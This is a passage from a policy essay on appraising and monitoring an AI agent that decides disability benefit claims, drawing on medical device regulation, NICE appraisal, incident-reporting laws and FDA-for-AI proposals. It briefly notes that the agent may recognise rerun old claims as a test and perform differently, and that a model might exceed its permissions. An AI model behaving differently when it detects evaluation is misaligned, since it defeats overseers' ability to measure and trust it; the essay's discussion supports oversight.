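Any chart of the agent's mistakes also depends on reviewers finding them. If reviewers get bored and miss more mistakes, the measured error rate will fall and the agent will appear to have improved. To check for this, the agency could add some claims with known mistakes to the sample and count how many the reviewers catch. It should still encourage complaints from applicants and staff, because a single complaint, such as one about a letter sent to the wrong person, can reveal a problem that six weeks of averages would hide.

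### Agreeing changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make specified changes to a device without applying to the regulator each time. FDA staff explained its three parts in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA asks for the same three parts in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

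The staff's example was a system that highlights possible cancers on live images. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster if accuracy stays above a set level. The company can therefore release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without applying again. It must apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change and the dose could affect safety. A planned change is also no longer covered by the plan if the company departs from the agreed tests or the new version fails them.

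Companies have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data was not used in training, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups. But the plans are optional, and only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

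British law does not yet provide for such plans, though the MHRA supports them. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, thought that a plan should exclude any change whose effects nobody could monitor, and that reducing human oversight was more likely to count as a significant change. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a national commission has since concluded that regulation should cover AI products throughout their life.

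Hill and colleagues want companies to give NICE a similar plan. NICE would use the plan to decide which changes should reopen its guidance, but would not approve the plan separately. The benefits agency could write its plan into the vendor's contract.

| Change | Test before full release | When the agency needs a new appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Rerun the 5,600 trial claims, then try it on a tenth of new claims | Errors may have risen by 0.8 points or more, or one group does much worse |
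| New wording in letters | Ask applicants to read the drafts, then compare their replies | The wording changes what applicants must prove |
| New format for medical reports | Caseworkers check 500 claims in that format | The agent would gain access to other people's records |
| New permission or use | No test is enough | Always |
| Fewer human checks | No test is enough | Always |

The limit of 0.8 points comes from the agency's earlier figures. The agent loses money once its error rate is about 1.3 points higher than the caseworkers', and it is already 0.5 points higher, which leaves about 0.8 points.

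If five updates each add 0.3 points of error, each looks acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they add 1.5 points and turn a gain of £12.50 a claim into a loss of £10. Delegates at the MHRA workshop agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change, but were unsure when it should trigger a reassessment. The agency can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing every update with the version it appraised. The FDA's plans also require the company to compare each modified device with the unmodified one.

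Rerunning old claims is only a first check, because the agent may recognise them as a test. A week's trial on new claims would catch a disastrous update, but it provides only 380 decisions, so it could miss a smaller decline in performance, as could the chart based on a tenth of decisions.

### Review triggers and silent updates

A plan cannot list every change that might matter. Hill and colleagues therefore propose a short list of changes that should always prompt a review:

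- a new intended use or a new claim about the product
- a different population or setting
- a different role in the service, or more autonomy
- major new connections to other systems
- changes to the safeguards

They would add triggers based on results: new safety signals, signs that the product works less well for some groups, and clear changes in the resources it uses. For the benefits agency, these might be an alarm on the control chart, a rise in successful appeals by second-language applicants, or a monthly bill well above the forecast.

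Hill and colleagues cite a warning by Aquino and colleagues that strict triggers may encourage vendors to update informally or without telling the buyer, while loose triggers let important changes through. For example, if every new model needed another seven-week trial, a vendor that updated its agent monthly would be tempted to describe a new model as routine maintenance.

The agency could reduce this temptation by requiring the vendor to report every change but reopening the appraisal only for the listed changes. The contract could also set the penalty for hiding a change much higher than the cost of reporting one.

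The agency should still run its own checks, since the vendor may not know when the company supplying its model changes something. It could run the agent on the same 200 old claims every night and record the answers. The agent may answer the same claim differently on two nights, so the agency would first need to measure how much the answers normally vary. If they suddenly shifted by more than that and the vendor had reported no change, the agency would have good reason to call the vendor.

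### What agents make easier and harder

Some parts of surveillance are easier with an agent than with a drug. The agency can record the version, the files consulted and every action for each claim, so it has a complete count of cases, which adverse-event databases lack. Suppose the agent misreads a hospital's new form for six weeks, and the form appears in 5% of claims. The agency could find all 1,140 affected claims, decide them again and pay what it owes. A drug company can recall unused tablets but not those patients have already taken. However, these records would not show which decisions were wrong, so someone would still have to read the claims.

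The agency can also release an update to a few offices first and return to the old version within minutes if something goes wrong. To help explain an alarm, it can check the random 5% of claims that still go to caseworkers. If the caseworkers' error rate rises too, the claims have probably become harder. This comparison is slow, though, because caseworkers handle so few claims.

Some parts of monitoring and withdrawal are harder for agents than for drugs. The vendor can change an agent remotely, whereas a drug company cannot alter tablets already in a patient's cupboard. Returning to an old version is possible only while someone still runs it, and AI companies regularly retire old models. The contract should give the agency several months' warning of any retirement, so that it can test the replacement while the old version is still available.

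People can also start using an agent for new tasks without any change to the software. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a condition outside its licence, but a general agent is much easier to use beyond its approved purpose. A caseworker who likes its summaries might ask it to draft a reply to an appeal, and within months half the office might be doing the same. There would be no software update to trigger a review. The agency could search the logs for appeal files or, better still, stop the agent from opening them.

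### Laws on reporting incidents

New AI laws require some companies to report incidents, but most wrong benefit decisions would fall outside these laws. The table compares the laws' main duties with those for medical devices in Great Britain.

| Rules | Who reports | What they must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British device rules | Manufacturers | Death, serious harm to health or a serious public health threat, including near misses | 2, 10 or 15 days |
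| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for uses such as benefits | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm, or loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
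| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU law is closest to medical vigilance, and its time limits are the same as the MHRA's. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits count as high-risk, and a public body that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. But this duty covers only incidents that lead to harm, so it is weaker on near misses than the device rules.

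The two American laws have a different purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an agent wrongly refused 10,000 disability claims, the harm would probably not meet this definition. When a developer reports an incident, California keeps the report confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so a customer might never learn that the report concerned the model it uses.

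The agency should therefore use the contract to set its own reporting duty for the vendor. Fifteen days is too long, because the agent would decide more than 8,000 further claims in that time. A limit of one day would be reasonable, and the duty should cover near misses and incidents that affect the vendor's other customers.

### Why withdrawal is rare

Health services seldom stop using a product merely because it turns out to be poor value, although regulators do remove dangerous ones. Patients and doctors notice when they lose a treatment, while the people who would benefit from the money saved do not know that they would. The manufacturer wants to protect its sales, and HTA committees spend most of their time on new products. Even a product that fails its trial can stay in use for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker confirm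 the benefit. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Germany's removal of 16 prescription apps suggests that withdrawal is easier when the rules make it the default. The agency's trial permission already lapsed unless the agency renewed it. Permission under full adoption could likewise end each year unless the agency's analysts show that the agent still performs well enough.

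Such a rule will fail if the agency cannot manage without the agent. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug can often try another. But if the agency has kept only 100 of its 400 caseworkers, they can decide about 950 claims a week, so after the agent is withdrawn the backlog will grow by 2,850 a week and pass 37,000 in three months. Disabled people would wait for money they need, which could easily do more harm than an agent with a 10.5% error rate. Managers would then have a good reason to keep a bad agent, and the vendor could raise its price.

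The agency also grows more dependent on the agent in ways that staff numbers do not show. New caseworkers may never have decided a claim without it, and experienced ones will get slower at doing so. Other teams may come to rely on the agent's summaries. If the vendor holds the logs and the standing instructions, the agency may not be able to move them to a different product.

The agency can make withdrawal more realistic by doing it in steps. It could first return to an earlier version of the agent. If that didn't help, it could take away the agent's power to issue refusals and have caseworkers review each one. Reviewing 80,000 refusals a year at 30 minutes each would occupy about 27 of the remaining 100 caseworkers full time. The agency would need to stop the agent completely only if a fault affected every kind of decision.

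For that case, the agency could appraise a second agent in advance and keep it ready. The second agent should run on a different company's model, because otherwise the same fault might disable both. The agency should also rehearse by switching the agent off in one office for a week each year to find out how many claims the staff can decide without it.

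## Who should carry out the appraisal and what force it should have

So far the benefits agency has appraised its own agent. Its analysts chose the comparator, estimated the cost of a wrong decision and ran the trial, and its managers will keep the savings. An applicant whom the agent refused would have good reason to distrust the result, even if the analysts did everything right.

NICE neither sells the products it appraises nor pays for them. Ministers' part in raising its threshold shows that it still comes under pressure, but outsiders can see how it reached its conclusions and challenge them.

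### What makes a verdict credible

HTA bodies rely on six practices to make their recommendations credible.

| Practice | What it guards against | How the benefits agency could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | A seller who reports only favourable results | Hire a university team with no ties to AI vendors |
| Declared interests | Committee members who gain from the decision | Publish members' shareholdings and consultancies, and exclude anyone with a direct stake |
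| Published reasoning | Conclusions that do not follow from the evidence | Publish the trial protocol, the value put on a wrong decision and the committee's reasons |
| Consultation | Mistakes that outsiders would notice | Invite comments from claimants' groups, staff unions and vendors |
| Lay members | Experts who overlook what matters to the public | Give seats to people who have claimed the benefit |
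| Appeal | Unfair procedure or an unreasonable conclusion | Let a panel from outside the agency hear complaints about the appraisal |

The agency could adopt the last five almost immediately. Vendors will object that their instructions and test results are confidential. Drug companies raise the same objection with NICE, which blacks out the sensitive figures and publishes the rest.

Declaring an interest does not remove it. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the report of a commission that advised the UK government, includes declarations of interest in an annex. The chair of the commission's technology group holds a professorship named after DeepMind, Google's AI company, and a trade body for device makers contributed to the group. Readers should know about these links, although neither is evidence of bias and a commission without them would probably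 have understood the technology less well.

Independent assessors are harder to arrange, partly because somebody has to choose and pay them. Leading American AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). An auditor who hopes for a second contract also has a reason to be lenient. NICE charges companies for most medicine appraisals but chooses the academics itself. The agency could likewise bill the vendor but choose the assessor itself.

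New York City's experience shows how little an audit requirement can achieve when employers are left to apply it to themselves. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

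An assessor also needs access to the agent. The benefits agency can require this in its contract with the vendor, but it may have no contract with the company that built the underlying model. In a letter to the US Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups complains that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

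Skills are also scarce. Few public bodies employ people who can rerun a vendor's tests or find out whether an agent recognises those tests. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a research charity, says in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that even in health, the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI.

Consultation and appeals may also take too long. NICE allows about four weeks for comments on a draft and three more for appeals, but an evaluation of an agent may stay useful for only five weeks. The agency could save most of that time by consulting once on the rules, including the loss assigned to a wrong decision and the result that would end a trial, and then applying them to each version of the agent without a new consultation. Appeals about the rules would also be settled before any version was appraised,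 so later appeals could claim only that the committee had misapplied the rules.

### A duty to fund

A positive NICE technology appraisal obliges the NHS to pay for the technology, and until recently this duty mostly concerned medicines. In February 2026 NICE announced the National HealthTech Access Programme for England and Wales, according to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026). The programme extends this arrangement to a small number of devices, tests and AI tools. According to NICE's *For NHS decision makers*, any that NICE recommends will receive national funding.

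The first two topics are a sponge on a string that collects cells from the gullet, and AI tools that look for prostate and breast cancer in images of tissue samples. NICE reports that ministers have also referred AI for chest X-rays, subject to further evidence. NICE had earlier asked for more research on all 13 chest X-ray products it examined, so the evidence would have to improve much more before requiring funding made sense.

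Without such a duty, access depends on where a patient lives. *Will the new National HealthTech Access Programme (NHAP) improve access* examined the availability of NICE-backed digital mental health products across England's integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services. SilverCloud was available in every board, Sleepio in 28% and iCT-PTSD in 8%. The effect of non-binding national advice can evidently vary widely between products.

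An earlier and narrower scheme, the MedTech Funding Mandate, supported four technologies in its first year, 2021/22. On average, patients could get them from over three-quarters of eligible providers, according to NHS England's *Medical technology (MedTech) funding mandate and support*. But use of two of the products kept rising after their ring-fenced national funding ended, so money was probably not the only cause of uptake.

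A duty to fund also gives companies a reason to produce good evidence, because a positive verdict brings guaranteed sales. But the duty takes money from whatever local managers would have bought instead, and they may know of a better use for it.

For an AI agent, guaranteed sales are a bigger problem. Suppose a ministry required the benefits agency to buy the agent, which now leaves the agency £12.50 better off per claim. The vendor could raise its fee from £10 to £22.50 before the agency was worse off than with caseworkers alone. The vendor would also have less reason to admit that an update had gone badly. A funding duty should therefore fix the price and end when the agent no longer matches its specification. It should also apply to any agent that passes the appraisal, so that vendors still have to compete.

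The benefits agency may not need a funding duty, because its headquarters can buy the agent for every office. A national duty is more useful where hundreds of councils or schools control their own budgets and some would never get round to buying a product that works.

### Duties to use it and to deal with it

NICE's mandate requires the budget holder to pay for a recommended drug, but doctors and patients can still refuse it. It is harder to justify requiring staff to use an agent than requiring the service to pay for it, and harder still to justify requiring citizens to deal with it.

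The case for requiring staff to use the agent is that a service cannot save money with a tool its staff ignore. If caseworkers could take back any claim from the agent, and took back a fifth of them, the agency would lose £12.50 on each of 40,000 claims, or £500,000 a year. Applicants' treatment would also vary with their caseworker's attitude to computers.

But caseworkers may know of problems that don't show up in the averages. The agency loses money on any type of claim where the agent adds more than about 1.3 percentage points of error, so it gains by taking those claims back. Experienced staff might notice such a problem, perhaps with claims about a rare illness, long before it appeared on the control chart. The agency should let them take claims back if they record why. If most of the reasons mention the same illness, the agency will know to test the agent on those claims next.

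Compulsion also separates responsibility for a decision from control over it. HTN reports that the National Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and health providers to set out each side's duties, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A caseworker who had no power to reject the agent's decision could hardly be blamed for it.

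Cost and fairness are also reasons to oblige applicants to use the agent. If 10% of them asked for a caseworker instead, the agency would lose about £250,000 a year. It would also have to run two queues, and the people who knew how to choose the better one would probably not be those who most needed it, such as second-language applicants who had never heard of the opt-out.

Even so, applicants should have an opt-out. A patient who refuses a drug can ask for a different treatment, but a disabled person has only one agency to apply to, so if using the agent were compulsory, they would have to accept it or go without money. British data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone using health data, unless the person explicitly consents or legislation allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The agency would have to satisfy that law before its agent could issue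 disability decisions that nobody had read. The opt-out seems cheap at £250,000, provided that the wait for a caseworker is not too long for applicants to afford.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Other proposals would apply earlier, before a developer releases a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) based its proposals on the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices. It proposed that developers of the most capable general models should have to prove at a series of approval gates that the models are safe, give regulators and independent auditors access to them, and keep monitoring them after release.

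The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It called the FDA a blunt comparison but drew two lessons from it. The FDA has far more power before a product reaches the market than afterwards, and it makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, including evidence that a product works.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examine more closely whether FDA-style approval would suit AI. They define approval regulation as licensing that requires a minimum of experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit advanced AI, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows the range of possible harms, harms can spread beyond the user, and many companies help make and deploy a single system. They think better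 tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these problems.

American policy has since moved towards review before release, though officials disagree about what to call it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models once they are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* describes the order President Trump signed on 2 June, which created a voluntary review, with wording that excludes any licensing or approval requirement. The investor David Sacks, a Trump ally, cited this wording when he denied that the order would become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

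By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily check whether that is right. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner notes that even the range of models it covers is unclear. A benefits agency told that its model had passed this review would not know what the review had tested.

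*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would give review a legal basis. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use.

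### Objections and replies

Critics of approval say it's too slow. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump worried his AI safety order would stifle American companies' lead while China was competing hard, and that the final version cut the government's review from up to 90 days to 30. On the agency's original estimates, waiting 38 weeks for a full appraisal would cost it about £0.5 million on average, but would save it about £2.6 million in the bad case. Review times also depend on staffing. After Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992, the FDA hired more reviewers and its approval times roughly halved over the next decade.

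The objection about speech is mostly American. A model produces text, and developers express ideas in code, so a rule requiring permission to publish a model could violate the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules for encryption code on this ground, although the court later withdrew the decision. Courts have not settled whether to treat a system that acts in the world differently from a published text. HTA largely avoids the problem, because a public body that declines to buy an agent does not stop anyone from publishing it.

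Regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the body that oversees it, is a more serious worry. Only large companies can easily afford approval, and they have the most influence over the rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one critic's reading, but companies will always try to shape such laws. Leaving them unregulated would give them even more control. It would be better to publish evidence and interests, so that outsiders can see capture, and to give them a right of appeal. In the benefits agency, capture by the buyer is more likely, because managers who have promised savings will be present every day.

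The problem of fit is also the hardest for a regulator to answer, because a general model has no single intended use to judge it against. An HTA body can ask about one use, with named tools, permissions and human checks, which is much easier to define than everything a model might be used for. It would still need someone else to examine dangers that come from the model itself.

For the same reason, approval could not replace HTA. In August 2024 the MHRA licensed lecanemab, a drug that slows early Alzheimer's disease. On the same day, NICE published draft guidance against paying for it because the benefit was too small to justify the cost. Likewise, none of the three American bills would establish whether the benefits agency's agent adds 0.5 or 2.5 points of error. A model that passed every test for catastrophic risk could still lose the agency £3.5 million a year.

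### The National Commission's recommendations

Meanwhile, Britain is reforming how it regulates AI in health care. The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after taking evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its report found broad public support for AI in health care, provided that safety standards are strong, human oversight is meaningful and patients know when AI is involved.

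The Commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. New AI products would start under close supervision and receive fuller permission as evidence accumulates. The benefits agency does something similar when it lets its agent draft letters before allowing it to issue decisions, but under the Commission's proposal a regulator would decide when to move to the next stage.

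The Commission also wants manufacturers to report more regularly on performance and to face fines if they break the rules. The public would be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents. Hospitals would get a toolkit for judging whether they are ready to use a product. Many manufacturers currently place their own software in the lowest risk class, and some of it may need checking before use, according to HTN.

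The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) announced that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The government promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. It committed only to "exploring" new pathways for staged authorisation. Accepting a recommendation means little until someone sets a date and a budget, so the timetable will be better evidence of the government's intentions than the acceptance.

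These reforms apply only to medical devices. Some NHS tools that only transcribe or summarise conversations fall outside that category, as does a benefits agent. Rules are also only part of the matter. The University of Cambridge (2026) observed that the practices that develop on wards and in clinics will influence how AI is integrated.

### Appraisal outside health

The closest equivalent of NICE outside health is the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that the British government set up with an endowment in 2011. It pays independent evaluators to test teaching methods, often in randomised trials, and publishes the cost of each method, the likely gain in pupils' progress and the strength of the evidence. Schools are free to ignore its recommendations.

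The EEF has already tested a general AI tool. In a trial published in December 2024, 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools planned lessons either with ChatGPT and a guide to using it, or without generative AI. Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week on planning, compared with 82 for the others, a saving of 31%. Experts who reviewed a sample of the lesson materials found no noticeable difference in quality. The trial had an independent evaluator, a comparator and a check on quality, all of which the government's figures for Copilot lacked. It did not measure whether pupils learned as much. Because ChatGPT was only helping the teachers, the trial also provides little evidence about agents that work alone.

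Running many trials does not guarantee clear answers. In 2019 Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis reviewed 141 large education trials commissioned by the EEF and its American counterpart. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, but the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a typical trial could not distinguish a useful gain from none. The benefits agency decides thousands of similar claims a week, so it could run trials large enough to give more precise estimates.

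An appraiser also needs money that politicians cannot easily withdraw. Since 2002, the US Department of Education has run the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching programmes. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of the department's research contracts, including work for the Clearinghouse. The EEF's endowment gives it some protection from a change of government.

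### One appraiser or several

A central body could appraise agents for every public service, or each sector could have its own. A central body would cost each agency less. Suppose a team able to test every new version of an agent costs £2 million a year. That would use up most of the £2.5 million that the benefits agency gains from a good agent. If ten agencies of the same size shared the team, each would pay £200,000, or £1 a claim. A central team could also negotiate access with AI companies that would ignore a single agency, and it would notice if the same fault appeared in tax and benefits in the same week.

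But a central team would know too little about disability claims to judge which comparator was realistic, which applicants the agent might treat worse, or how a wrongful refusal would harm somebody who is ill. Lobbyists would also have more reason to target a single body, and its mistakes would affect every service at once.

It seems best to split the work between a central team and sector committees. The central team would test the model for dangers that do not depend on the sector, such as leaking records or exceeding its permissions, and would collect incident reports. The sector committees would choose comparators, run trials and decide what a better result is worth. European countries already divide the appraisal of new cancer drugs in a similar way. The central team should publish its results without a pass mark, because busy managers would read "passed" as permission to buy.

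No existing British body could do all of this. UK AISI can test models but has no experience of valuing benefits. NICE has that experience, but only in health and social care. The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament on whether departments spend money well, is independent and understands public services, but it could hardly audit its own choice of agent.

The benefits agency cannot wait for someone to create a dedicated appraisal body. Its minister could appoint a committee from outside the agency, with a university team as assessors and some former claimants as members. The committee should be able to refuse permission on safety grounds. Its verdict on value for money should be advisory, because putting a price on a wrong decision is partly a political judgement. A minister who rejects that advice and goes ahead should have to publish the reasons before the agent decides its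 first claim.
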